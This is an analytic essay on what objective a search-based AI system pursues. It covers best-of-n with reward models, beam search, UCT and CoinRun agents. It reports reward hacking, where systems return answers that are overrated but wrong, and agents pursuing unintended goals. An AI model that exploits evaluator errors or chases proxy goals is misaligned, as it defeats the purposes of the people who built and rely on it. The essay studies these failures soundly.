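On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the answers that the reward model scored highest were almost always wrong. One example from GSM8K suggests what it was rewarding. The question was how much more laundry one person does than another. The highest-scoring of 1,000 answers was a long, orderly derivation that used the wrong person's total halfway through and got 50 pounds instead of 100. After the researchers subtracted the prediction error, it dropped to 996th.

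The remedy gives the assembly a second standard for telling when a score is suspect, which AIXI lacks. The system's new ability to recognize its evaluator's mistakes does not prove that it was already aiming at correct answers, because a defender of the evaluator view can reply, as with any corrected evaluator, that the engineers have changed the system's objective. That reply is consistent, but it can be made about any safeguard that changes how the system ranks answers, so the view is hard to test by adding safeguards.

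### When the score and the task come apart

Errors in the scores are not enough to make quality fall. Gao and colleagues considered a score that equals true quality plus independent noise, with both following bell curves. If both average zero, the expected quality of an answer with score s is

s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If noise and quality vary equally, half of every gain in score is a gain in quality. Selection then partly favors noise, but adding drafts always improves quality. Since the measured curves fall, real evaluators must make other kinds of errors, such as ones that are especially common among the highest scores.

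*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* relates the shape of the curve to how true quality changes along the score ranking. If quality falls as scores rise at the very top of the ranking, generating enough drafts will make the output worse. In one experiment, the researchers took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the score misleading only for a small group at the top. When that group was the top 5%, a softer selection rule, which favors high scores without always taking the highest, gave true rewards about 10% better than best-of-n once n reached about 50. This is roughly consistent with the percentile formula, because the best of 50 drafts comes from the top 5% about 92% of the time.

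The paper also states a theorem that the curve has at most one turning point for any bounded measure of quality, which is too general. The result holds if quality changes direction only once along the ranking, but otherwise the curve can turn again. Suppose the policy in the three-answer example also writes a superb answer once in a million drafts, with a true value of 3 and a score of 4. Quality still rises to a peak near n = 38 and then falls, reaching about 0.03 at n = 10,000, where nearly every returned answer is overrated. But at n = 3,000,000 the system returns the superb answer 95% of the time. An observer might conclude that the system pursued quality, then high scores, then quality again. The evaluator view explains all three stages with one goal, which is a point in its favor.

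For questions with right and wrong answers, the analysis by Yano and colleagues implies that accuracy approaches 100% as the number of drafts grows if the very highest scores go almost entirely to correct answers, but accuracy may fall first. If correct answers score one point lower on average than wrong ones and their scores have a standard deviation a quarter of a point larger, the best correct answer typically overtakes the best wrong one only after roughly 3,000 drafts.

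A stronger condition is that average quality never drops as the score rises. More drafts then can't reduce expected quality, because they only move the returned answer up the ranking. Selecting for the evaluator's score therefore never works against the intended task, whatever the budget. Whether we say the system pursues high scores or good answers, we should expect quality to hold steady or improve with n, so the dispute over whose objective it has makes no visible difference.

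This agreement depends on the policy as well as the evaluator. If the policy in the three-answer example never wrote overrated answers, every draft's score would equal its true value, and the two curves would be identical at every n. The evaluator would still give 3 points to any overrated answer it received. If later fine-tuning led the policy to write such answers, the curves would differ again even though the evaluator had not changed.

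The evidence suggests we shouldn't count on agreement. Yano and colleagues used reward models from near the top of a public ranking to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model, covering mathematics, formal proofs and programming. Correct answers had higher average scores, but incorrect answers often had a wider spread, and this combination makes accuracy rise and then fall as more answers are drawn. They also proposed a program that decides when to stop drawing answers without knowing which are correct. It fits two bell curves to the scores and stops when the lower-scoring group has the wider spread and the estimated crossover has passed. On problems where accuracy would have fallen, this improved accuracy and saved computation. If the evaluator view is right, the program improves accuracy by limiting how well the system pursues its objective.

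Even when correct answers dominate the highest scores, adding drafts reduces failures more slowly with a learned evaluator than with a perfect checker. With a perfect checker, the system fails only if all n drafts are wrong, and the chance of that falls exponentially with n. Yano and colleagues found that when an imperfect evaluator's scores follow a bell curve, the failure rate falls only about as fast as a power of n.

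### How far an evaluator can take a search

Recent theory tries to say how many drafts an evaluator can support. Sriraman and Block measure an evaluator's error, ε, by how often it misranks two random drafts from the policy. They then ask how far best-of-n falls short of some better policy, where each earns credit for the share of comparisons it wins against the original policy's drafts. Up to a constant factor, the shortfall is at most

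N × ε × log(1/ε) + (what N drafts are too few to reach)

where N is the number of drafts. The second term shrinks as N grows because a larger sample is more likely to contain something as good as the better policy would write. The first term grows because selection can make an answer up to N times as likely as before, and with it any error the evaluator makes there. In the three-answer example, the evaluator misranks about one pair in 500, so N × ε alone reaches 1 at about 500 drafts. A shortfall in win rate can't exceed 1, so by then the guarantee has become empty. Sriraman and Block prove that, with N well chosen, no method that works only from drafts and scores can have a much better guarantee.

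Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, connect the limit to the evaluator's training. In their model, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(K, log M)

where K is the KL divergence that the system may use and M is the number of comparisons in the evaluator's training data. Once K passes log M, more search can't help, because the evaluator hasn't learned enough to tell the best answers apart. In best-of-n, K is about log n − 1, so the useful number of drafts grows roughly in proportion to the number of training comparisons.

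They tested the data part of the formula by training evaluators on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model standing in for human judgment. They then used best-of-n with up to 8,192 drafts on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest true reward at any budget. For their smallest evaluator, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, though a plain logarithm did almost as well at 99.0%. Under this formula, improving an evaluator takes far more data, since 500 times as much raises √log M by only about 40%.

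These results support part of the evaluator view. How much a system gains from extra search depends heavily on what its evaluator has learned, and a developer who wants to use larger search budgets should improve the evaluator. But the curves would look the same if the evaluator were only a poor guide to some other goal.

### One draft, and answers nobody writes

At n = 1, the system returns its only draft whatever the score, so deleting the evaluator would not change any output. It seems odd to say that the system was already pursuing the evaluator's ranking.

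The representational account requires a goal to guide choices, and at n = 1 the evaluator's scores guide none. A defender could compare the system to a voter with one name on the ballot, who still has political preferences, but those preferences guide plenty of other choices. It is better to concede that, on this account, the assembly doesn't have the evaluator's goal until n = 2, when the evaluator changes the output half the time. Whether it has the goal then depends on n, but only at the step from one draft to two. From two drafts to a million, the defender can still say that the system only gets better at pursuing the same goal.

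The other objection is that the evaluator ranks every possible answer, while the system chooses only among those the policy writes. The answer the evaluator scores highest could be gibberish so improbable that no real system would draw enough drafts to include it, so it seems a poor guide to the goal of a system that draws 40. Some translation models even give their highest score to an empty output.

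The usual reply is that limited options don't change what someone wants. A shopper who can buy only what is on the shelf still chooses by their own tastes. The percentile formula makes this more precise, because with 40 drafts the returned answer is at the 97.6th percentile on average under any policy. The evaluator and n determine how far up the ranking the system goes, and the policy determines which answers are found there. I think this saves the claim that the evaluator gives the search its direction, even at small budgets. But the goal is then "score as high as possible among answers this policy is likely to write", which mentions the policy.

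It also leaves out the rule that uses the scores. Sriraman and Block propose a variant that draws N answers and returns one at random from the highest-scoring 1/M of them, where the operator sets M. With M = 10 in the three-answer example, the top tenth contains 1 overrated answer for every 99 good ones. However large N becomes, the system returns an overrated answer only about 1% of the time, and its expected true value settles near 1.98, higher than best-of-n reaches at any budget. At N = 10,000, best-of-n with the same policy and evaluator would return an overrated answer almost every time. A tester looking for a model's worst answers could keep the same evaluator and return the lowest-scoring answer. The limit argument works only for a rule that always returns the top-scoring answer, so the objective depends on the search procedure as well as the evaluator's ranking.

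## The view that the search procedure has an objective of its own

Machine translation is a good place to study what a search procedure contributes, because one network can act as both policy and evaluator. The network assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a translation gives the probability of the whole translation, which also serves as its score. Engineers can then change the search procedure without changing the proposals or the scores.

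### Exact search in translation

The best-known experiment of this kind is dated, because it used translation networks much smaller than today's language models. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) had one network translate 2,169 English sentences into German with different search procedures. Greedy search takes the most probable token at every step. Beam search with a width of 10 keeps the ten most probable partial translations, and exact search finds the most probable translation overall. They measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's word sequences match a human translator's version.

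| Search procedure | BLEU | Missed the most probable translation | Returned nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% of sentences | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. This can happen because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. For example, a good translation with 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, has a total probability of 0.8^20, or about 1.2%. If the network assigns a 2% probability to ending the sentence immediately, the empty translation scores higher. Beam search can miss it because partial translations of one or two tokens still have higher probabilities and may displace it from the few candidates the search keeps.

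Beam search with a width of 100 still missed the most probable translation for 53.6% of sentences. Larger widths missed it less often, but BLEU fell because the translations became too short. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that such systems need "just the right amount of beam search errors".

The network was mainly bad at comparing translations of different lengths. On about half of the test sentences, exact search scored 37.0 when restricted to the length of beam search's output, the same score as beam search.

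### The most probable outputs of language models

Later work found the same problem in larger models. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) ran exact search with 1,000 prompts on LLaMA-7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, and on Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions of it trained to follow instructions. The most probable output was empty for 70.7% of prompts with LLaMA-7B, 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco. Blocking the empty output doesn't solve the problem. When *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) blocked it with LLaMA-7B, 17.2% of the most probable outputs were a LaTeX command that closes a block of code.

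Such searches are rarely practical. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) proves that finding a language model's most probable output is NP-hard, so nobody expects a method that is fast for every model. Exact search often finishes anyway because it can drop any partial output that is less probable than a complete output it has found.

Yoshida and colleagues argue that better training might not fix the problem, because even a perfectly trained model could have a terrible most probable output. Suppose a scientific paper has 2^100 equally good possible abstracts, and one training example in a trillion contains one of ten junk texts instead. A perfect model gives each good abstract a probability of about 10^−30 and each junk text about 10^−13. The most probable output is therefore junk, although sampling from the model would produce junk only about once in a trillion tries.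 Open-ended prompts are the most vulnerable because the model spreads probability over many good answers.

Probability is still not a reliable guide to correctness in more recent models. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, tested eight ways of generating text on six benchmarks, with models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo3 families. Within a benchmark, more probable answers were usually more often correct. But among repeated answers to the same prompt, the correlation between probability and correctness averaged about zero on every benchmark except one in mathematics. Probability seems more useful for telling easy questions from hard ones than for telling right answers from wrong ones, which is what a search procedure needs it for.

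Changing the score used to guide a search can reverse the effect of widening it. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, ran beam search over steps of reasoning on 5,975 questions. When each model scored steps by how predictable the text was to that model, widening the beam from 1 to 4 lowered accuracy by 5.4 percentage points for Llama and 3.9 for Mistral, and barely changed it for Qwen. With a separately trained scorer, the same change raised accuracy by 6.2 points for Llama, 8.9 for Mistral and 3.4 for Qwen. *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs* (2025) trained a translation model to give better translations higher probabilities. Beam search with a width of 5 then did about as well as best-of-100, whereas before the training it had done worse than best-of-10.

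These results suggest that the scores were at fault in the translation experiment, which is consistent with the evaluator view. But if the system's goal is to produce the most probable text, beam search is bad at achieving it, and people valued beam search for decades because of this weakness. This raises the question of whether beam search was good at something else.

### An objective for beam search

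Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, looked for an objective that beam search maximizes exactly. They started from surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of a token's probability, so an unlikely token has high surprisal. Exact search minimizes the total surprisal of a sentence. They added a penalty R with a weight λ:

log p(y|x) − λ × R(y)

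For greedy search, R is the sum of the squared differences between each token's surprisal and the lowest surprisal available at that step. At λ = 0, the maximum is the most probable sentence. As λ grows without limit, the penalty for departing from the most probable next token outweighs any gain in the sentence's probability, and the maximum is the sentence greedy search returns. A similar penalty on sets of k partial sentences gives beam search of width k.

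Meister and colleagues connected this penalty to the linguistic hypothesis that speakers prefer to spread information evenly through a sentence. This preference would explain why English speakers often include the optional "that" in "the family that you cook for", since leaving it out makes "you" carry more information at once. An empty translation is very uneven because its only token, the end marker, is highly surprising.

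They then wrote other penalties that measure unevenness without referring to beam search. One adds up the squares of the surprisals. In the 20-token example, each token has a surprisal of 0.22, so the squares add up to about 1.0. The empty translation has a single surprisal of 3.9, whose square is 15.3. Its advantage in log-probability is 0.55, so any λ above about 0.04 makes the full translation score higher.

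If beam search works partly because it favors evenness, exact search with a penalty for unevenness should also produce good text. Meister and colleagues confirmed this prediction, with BLEU scores approaching those of beam search at its best width. The penalties also limited the loss of quality at very large beam widths. On 1,000 English–French sentences, ordinary beam search's score fell from 36.4 BLEU at a width of 5 to 14.7 at a width of 500, while every modified objective they tested stayed above 35.

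But evenness is only part of the explanation. The two penalties that measured it most directly did worst of those Meister and colleagues tried. *On the Depth between Beam Search and Exhaustive Search for Text Generation* (Jinnai, Morimura and Honda, 2023) tested beam searches that look up to three tokens ahead. Looking two tokens ahead gave the best translations overall on its 100 test sentences, although they were less even than those from ordinary beam search. Jinnai and colleagues suggested that good translations need a balance between probability and evenness. If so, beam search with a moderate width roughly achieves that balance, and the objective attributed to it describes it only approximately.

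### An objective for best-of-n

Best-of-n allows an exact answer if no two drafts ever tie. Let F(y) be the probability that a random draft from the policy π scores below answer y. For the system to return y, one of the n drafts must be y and the other n − 1 must all score lower. The probability of returning y is therefore

q_n(y) = n × F(y)^(n−1) × π(y)

Now take any distribution q over answers and calculate its KL divergence from q_n. Writing out the logarithm of q_n and rearranging gives

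(n − 1) × E[log F] − KL(q, π) = −log n − KL(q, q_n)

where the average E is over answers drawn from q. On the right, log n is fixed, and the divergence is never negative and is zero only when q equals q_n. So best-of-n's output distribution, and no other, maximizes the left-hand side. That is its objective. The first term rewards answers that rank high among the policy's drafts, and the second penalizes distance from the policy.

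The equation also shows why best-of-n's divergence from the policy depends only on n. The average of log F under best-of-n is always −1/n, and substituting this gives the earlier formula, log n − (n − 1)/n.

Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, asked which objective best-of-n optimizes so that they could train a policy on it. Because real drafts can repeat, they derived a slightly longer exact formula, for which (n − 1) × E[log F] minus the divergence is a lower bound. They used this work to train a small language model to write positive movie reviews in a single draft, without the search. Among the training methods they compared, theirs produced half of the results with the best trade-offs between positive sentiment and distance from the original policy, though best-of-n itself did better.

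The three-answer example shows the trade-off if we add a tiny random amount to each score to break ties. At n = 10, an overrated answer is 10 times as likely as in a single draft, and a good answer is about 6.5 times as likely. At n = 1,000, an overrated answer is 632 times as likely, and a good answer is only 3.7 times as likely. As n grows, the system moves further from the policy to gain the last few places in the ranking.

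People often describe best-of-n more loosely, as raising the expected score while staying close to the policy. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, showed that this description becomes accurate for very long outputs if every token is independent of the others and the score is a sum over tokens. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, extended the result to outputs in which each token can depend on earlier ones. For a single choice, they found that the match is exact only if the scores have a maximum and follow a particular exponential distribution below it, which makes the score equal to log F on a different scale. Otherwise the two differ, because best-of-n ignores the size of the gaps between scores, while a system that maximizes the expected score would give large gaps more weight.

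### One trade-off or many goals

The objective depends on n, the number of drafts, so we could say that the system has a different goal for each n. The next table supports this reading. Each row rates the outputs of three systems by the objective for one value of n, and higher numbers are better.

| Objective | Best-of-10 | Best-of-100 | Best-of-1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For n = 10 | −2.3 | −3.7 | −5.9 |
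| For n = 100 | −11.3 | −4.6 | −6.0 |
| For n = 1,000 | −101.3 | −13.6 | −6.9 |

Each system does best by its own objective. Going from 10 drafts to 100 makes the system worse by the objective for n = 10, because it moves further from the policy than that objective justifies. So we can't say that a larger budget makes the system better at the whole objective it had before.

The same mathematics allows another reading, in which the goal is always to rank as high as possible and n only sets how far the system can move from the policy. Best-of-10 is 1.40 nats from the policy, and no other distribution within that distance has as high an average log F. The same is true of best-of-100 at 3.62 nats. On this reading, best-of-10 stays closer to the policy because its limit is tighter, which doesn't show that staying close is part of its goal.

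Both readings fit the equations, but the way best-of-n works favors the second. The program stays close to the policy because it has only n drafts to choose from. It never calculates its distance from the policy or picks a lower-scoring draft to reduce that distance. Training a policy with an explicit KL penalty is different, because designers write the penalty into the objective and choose its weight.

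Zenn and Geiping describe power sampling, another method with a similar setting. It raises the probability of every whole output to the power α and rescales the results. This maximizes the average log-probability plus 1/α times the entropy, which measures how widely the outputs vary. As α grows, variety counts for less, and the method approaches exact search. We can again describe a change in α as a new goal or as a different balance between two fixed goals. But we can't explain the change by limited computation, as we could for the driver, because someone chooses α and it doesn't measure how much computation the system has.

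On either reading, the best-of-n objective doesn't belong to the search procedure alone, because F depends on both the policy and the evaluator. In the three-answer example, good answers fall between the 89.9th and 99.9th percentiles of the policy's drafts, so a typical one is near the 95th. Suppose the developers retrain the policy to write good answers 90% of the time instead of 10%, with fewer ordinary answers and as many overrated ones as before. A typical good answer is then near the 55th percentile, although the evaluator still scores it at 2. The order of the answers hasn't changed, as someone who holds the evaluator view can reply, but log F also determines how much distance from the policy a gain in rank is worth, and that has changed.

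One can also describe best-of-n without giving it an objective. F(y)^(n−1) is the probability that n − 1 other drafts all score below y, so q_n is the distribution of drafts that have outscored n − 1 others. The fastest of 1,000 runners will probably be faster than the fastest of 10, whether or not the race has a goal. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, make a related argument about training language models. They treat the original model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence, so that training approximates an updated belief. They call the usual reward-maximization description "just a redescription" that happens to be correct for one choice of reward.

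Korbak and colleagues also distinguish between two failures, choosing the wrong target and approximating the right one badly. In the translation experiment, the target was wrong, and beam search helped by approximating it badly. The distinction is also useful for understanding other declines in quality, because more search doesn't always bring a system closer to its target.

### When more search leads to worse moves

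Researchers found the first examples in games in the 1980s. Game programs commonly used minimax. It searches a fixed number of moves ahead, evaluates the positions it reaches, and carries the values back up the game tree, taking the highest where the program is to move and the lowest where the opponent is. Searching further ahead improved play in chess and checkers. But Dana Nau showed mathematically that for a large class of games and evaluation functions, it made the choice of move more random, unless the search reached the end of the game.

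Judea Pearl's board-splitting game was a standard example. The players start with a square board filled at random with 1s and 0s. One player divides it vertically, keeps one part and discards the rest, and the other does the same horizontally. They take turns until one square is left, and the horizontal player wins if it contains a 1. Counting the 1s is a fairly accurate way to evaluate a board, but in large enough games, programs that did so made worse choices when they looked further ahead.

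Abramson (1985), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, suspected that the count was missing forced wins, such as a complete row of 1s for the horizontal player. A new evaluator that recognized several such patterns removed the problem in every case where it had occurred with the old one. This result is consistent with attributing the objective to the evaluator, since the deeper search was relying on a faulty score.

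That explanation doesn't work for a result in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022), which studied UCT, the most widely used form of Monte Carlo tree search. In each round, UCT follows a path down the tree, choosing moves by their average value plus a bonus for moves it has rarely tried. A constant, c, sets the size of the bonus. UCT then evaluates one new position and updates the averages along the path. When the search budget runs out, it plays the move with the highest average.

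Their theorem says that UCT can make worse decisions with a larger budget even if the evaluator gives the true value of every position. It has two conditions. First, every position in the game is a win for one side, and a player who can win always has exactly one move that keeps the win. Second, with a budget of N positions, c must be at least √(N³ / (2 log N)). This minimum is about 330 for 100 positions and 233,000 for 10,000, while programs usually use values around 1. With c this large, UCT spreads its search almost evenly over the tree.

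A game with two moves in every position shows why this fails. Suppose the program can win, and the search examines every position down to some depth after each of the program's two moves. The table shows the share of those positions that are wins for the program.

| Positions examined after each move | Wins after the right move | Wins after the wrong move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 7 | 71% | 29% |
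| 63 | 62% | 52% |
| 1,023 | 56.2% | 55.2% |

The evaluator is right about all of these positions, and looking at one position after each move is enough to choose correctly. But most positions in a large tree are deep in it, after both players have made many blunders, where the first move has little effect on who is winning, so the two averages become almost equal. Chance differences in which of the deepest positions the search has reached can then decide the move, and the program's choice approaches a random guess.

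The condition on c is extreme, but the effect also appeared in experiments with much lower values. Nguyen and Ramanujan generated 500 artificial games for each combination of settings and gave UCT between 10 and 100,000 rounds of search, with an imperfect evaluator based on those of real game programs. When only one move kept a win, UCT got worse with more search at every setting they tried. When each alternative lost with a probability of 0.9, this happened mainly when positions had many moves and the exploration bonus was large. At a probability of 0.5, the problem almost disappeared. In about 40% to 50% of the chess positions they sampled, more than nine in ten alternatives lost, but they left open whether UCT has this problem in real games.

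This case clearly shows that a decline in quality isn't always a sign of a new goal. The evaluator's scores equal success at the intended task, so the system can't be shifting toward something the evaluator wrongly rewards. A program that had started trying to lose would choose losing moves more often than chance, whereas this one becomes unable to tell the moves apart. The simplest description is that it is still pursuing a win but has become worse at finding one. For best-of-n, an evaluator this accurate would guarantee that more drafts never reduce expected quality, but not every way of using the scores has that guarantee.

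### Contrived objectives

Any program maximizes the objective that gives 1 to whatever it outputs and 0 to everything else, so UCT also exactly maximizes something. More generally, any behaviour fits some reward. Finding an objective that a search procedure maximizes is therefore trivial.

Part of the work on beam search is open to this objection. As λ grows without limit, the greedy penalty amounts to requiring whatever greedy search does. The evenness penalties are different, because Meister and colleagues defined them without mentioning beam search and used them to predict how exact search would perform. That prediction could easily have been wrong. An objective that just lists beam search's outputs could not be used to predict anything about another procedure.

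The objective for best-of-n is less useful for prediction. We can work out what the system returns at n = 1,000 from the selection rule, and calling the result a maximum adds nothing to that calculation. The objective did give Amini and colleagues a target for training a policy, but a useful training target needn't be a goal that the original system had. On the representational account, it probably wasn't one, because best-of-n compares raw scores and never calculates F. The behavioural account gives more support for treating it as the system's goal, since the objective fits the outputs exactly at every n, though getting that fit requires knowing the policy and the evaluator.

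UCT can also be described this way. It plays the move with the highest average value, so we could say that its objective is to reach parts of the game where many of the positions it has explored are wins. This description predicts that UCT will underestimate the danger in a position where most continuations are good for it but the opponent has one short forced win. Nguyen and Ramanujan mention earlier research that argued that UCT has this weakness in games like chess. The description therefore passes a test that a contrived objective would fail. It also applies at every budget, so it doesn't require the goal to change when play gets worse. Most engineers would still call the averaging a flaw, because they built the program to win.

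## The view that the objective is what the designers intended

On the design-intent view, a system's objective is the task its designers made it for. A game program that plays worse the longer it searches is flawed only if its job is to win. Likewise, researchers blamed the empty translations on "model errors", but those outputs were errors only because people had built the network to translate. On this view, the system in the three-answer example still has quality as its objective at n = 1,000 and is malfunctioning.

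Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, explains Saul Kripke's argument that a machine's physical workings don't determine which program it is supposed to run, and so don't determine what counts as a malfunction. A computer that answers "125" when asked for 68 + 57 may be adding correctly, or it may be malfunctioning while running an unusual program that should give a different answer. A stuck gear is a fault under one program but correct under another. If Kripke is right, anyone who calls an output a malfunction is relying on something outside the machine, and the designers' plans are the obvious candidate.

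### What the choice of budget reveals

Designers' choice of how many answers to sample is evidence of what they intend. In best-of-n, the expected score never falls as n grows, so someone who cares only about the score has no reason to stop increasing n except to save compute. Engineers who stop because the answers are getting worse, as they might with the math verifier whose accuracy peaked at about 400 solutions, must be judging answers by something other than the score.

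*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* turns this into a procedure. Its program, HedgeTune, starts from a sample of answers with both an evaluator's score and a true reward. It converts each score to a percentile u and finds the n that solves

∫₀¹ r(u) × (1 + n log u) × u^(n−1) du = 0

where r(u) is the true reward at that percentile. The left-hand side is the rate at which the expected true reward changes with n, so the solution marks the peak if the reward rises and then falls. The evaluator can't supply r(u), which has to come from somewhere else, such as a slower and more expensive judge. (In the paper's experiments it came from a second reward model, trained on human preferences.) If the evaluator's scores always work against the true reward, the best budget is a single draft.

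A chosen budget can still leave the designers' aim unclear, because drafts cost money. In the three-answer example, an engineer who wants quality and has free computation stops at 38 drafts. An engineer who wants only high scores also stops at 38 if a draft costs the equivalent of 0.0028 points, since the 39th would raise the expected score by only 0.0027. If drafts cost a tenth as much, the second engineer goes on to about 1,270, while the first stays at 38. We therefore learn more about designers' aims from how they respond to a change in price than from any one setting.

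All of this is evidence about the designers. To draw a conclusion about the system from it, we also need the premise that a system has the objective its designers gave it. There are two different ways to defend that premise.

### Intentions and selection histories

One way to identify a system's objective is to appeal to what its makers intended. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on artifacts describes several theories of this kind. In Karen Neander's theory, an intention gives a thing its function immediately, with no history needed, so someone who pounds in a nail with the heel of a shoe gives the heel that function. Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas tie a thing's function to a plan for using it, which designers pass on to users, and they also require some justification for believing that the plan will work.

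The other way is to appeal to a history of selection. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) defines a proper function roughly like this: a thing has the function F if it is a copy of earlier things that did F and exists partly because they did. Hearts are for pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood and so helped their owners leave descendants. A thing can also derive the function F from its producer, if the producer's own function is to get F done by making such things. Millikan counts human intentions among these producers, so on her account a new invention gets its function from the intention behind it.

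On this account, a thing can have a function and usually fail at it. Millikan's example is a mating display, which may usually fail to attract a mate. A failure rate of 63% therefore does not by itself rule out a function. But we cannot keep any goal we like by blaming every failure on faulty instruments, because a thing has a function only if past successes or an actual plan gave it that function.

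Because purpose depends on this history, an exact double of a person, formed by a chance collision of molecules, would have no purposes. Its heart would pump blood without being *for* pumping blood. Millikan accepts this and argues that the double would resemble a purposeful thing the way fool's gold resembles gold.

Something similar could happen with AI systems. Suppose two companies run identical best-of-n systems that generate 38 drafts per question. One company chose 38 by checking answers by hand. The other used a tuning program that raised n until the gain in score no longer justified the cost of another draft. If both teams wanted good answers, both systems have quality as their objective on the intention version of the view. On the selection version, their objectives differ even though the systems behave identically, because the first company's tuning selected for quality and the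 second's for score.

Training causes the same split within the policy. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein treat training as a form of artificial selection. They argue that a set of weights gets its function from its role in reducing the loss, the number that training minimizes. They don't think it matters that training adjusts weights toward a lower loss while natural selection works on random mutations, because both involve a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal pursuit of it.

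Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models can represent the world, and they don't discuss best-of-n. But if they are right, a policy trained against a reward model has the function of earning high scores from it. It also has the derived function of giving the useful answers its makers wanted. The two functions usually coincide in ordinary artifacts such as can openers, but they can conflict in a policy trained on an imperfect reward model. There are then two answers to what the system is for, even on Millikan's theory alone.

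### What a score stands for

Designers probably think of an evaluator's score as a reading, like a fuel gauge's. A gauge doesn't aim at "full", but it can read full when the tank is empty. If scores work the same way, the 3 points for a proof with a hidden error are a false reading of the proof's quality, and a system that returns the proof has acted on bad information.

A representation can be false only if it stands for something other than whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and believes it is a cat. If her belief represented whatever causes it, it would be a belief that there is a cat or a small fox, and she would be right. By the same reasoning, an evaluator's top score would mean that an answer is excellent or subtly wrong, and no evaluator could make a mistake.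 To allow for error, Fred Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. Developers train reward models on people's choices between answers, so on this theory a reward model's score presumably represents what people prefer.

What people prefer may still differ from what is good. If the raters missed the hidden error too, a high score accurately reflects their preference but not the quality of the answer. Random mistakes by raters matter less. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* simulated disagreement among raters with 25% label noise. If a quarter of the labels are reversed at random, the rest still favor the right answer in each pair, so the best prediction doesn't change. But when raters keep making the same mistake, a reward model fits its training data better by learning to make it too. On the selection version, reproducing the mistake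 is part of what training favored, while on the intention version it is a defect.

Philosophers also disagree about which part of a system determines what its internal states represent. Millikan emphasizes the part that uses the representation, and asks what must be true for that part to do its job in the way that made it successful in the past. On her view, if the job of the selection rule that uses the scores is to return good answers, the scores represent quality.

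Neander emphasizes the part that produces the representation. Selection can't favor sensitivity to what a system can't detect. If the error in the proof is too subtle for the reward model, its score represents only features it can detect, such as orderly steps and a confident tone. On this theory, the flawed proof deserved its 3 points. The two theories disagree about whether the evaluator in the three-answer example makes any mistakes. Neander's theory covers sensory perception, so applying it to reward models is an extrapolation.

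### The frog and the coin

The standard example in this debate is a frog that flicks its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. Some state inside the frog triggers the flick. The philosopher Bergman lists three things this state might plausibly represent: a fly, food, or a small, dark, moving object. It doesn't seem to represent BB pellets, although a pellet can trigger it.

Jerry Fodor imagines a frog living where all flies are small, dark, moving things and all such things are flies. Frogs there that snap at one necessarily snap at the other, so selection favors both equally, and its history fits either description of what the frog's internal state represents. A frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake if that state represents flies, but is right if it represents small, dark, moving things.

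Millikan's theory implies that the state represents frog food, while Neander's implies that it represents something small, dark and moving. Nicholas Agar combines the two and says it represents small, dark, moving food. The encyclopedia says that the leading theories have ample resources to deal with the problem, though their solutions differ. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, however, cites more than a dozen attempted solutions and says the consensus is that none is convincing, before offering its own.

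Fodor's assumption is unrealistic for frogs, but programmers can make it exactly true, as they did for the CoinRun agents by always putting the coin at the right-hand end of the training levels. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, points out that "get the coin" and "go to the right" are the same reward function on such levels. A trainer who rewarded coins would make the same changes to the weights as one who gave an equal reward for reaching the end. If they also started from the same weights and used the same random numbers, they would produce the same agent, and no one could tell from the history of selection which of them had trained it.

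The theories that conflict over the frog also seem to conflict here. Past agents earned their reward by touching the coin, so reasoning like Millikan's favors the coin as the objective. The value network's estimates hardly responded to coins, so reasoning like Neander's favors the right-hand end.

Even the designers' intentions, which look more decisive, don't give a simple answer. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the game, states that the goal is to "collect the single coin that lies at the end of the level". That description mentions both the coin and the end of the level, and the game's designers had no need to choose between them. These particular agents were also trained by different people, Langosco and colleagues, who wanted to demonstrate agents pursuing the wrong goal. An agent that ran past the coin therefore helped their research by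 failing the standard they had set for it.

Sometimes designers have no relevant intention. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases where the red line was in the way. They call this a wrong goal only "if it is meant to collect lines and not gems". A designer who had thought only about yellow lines would not have decided whether the agent should pursue the color or the shape.

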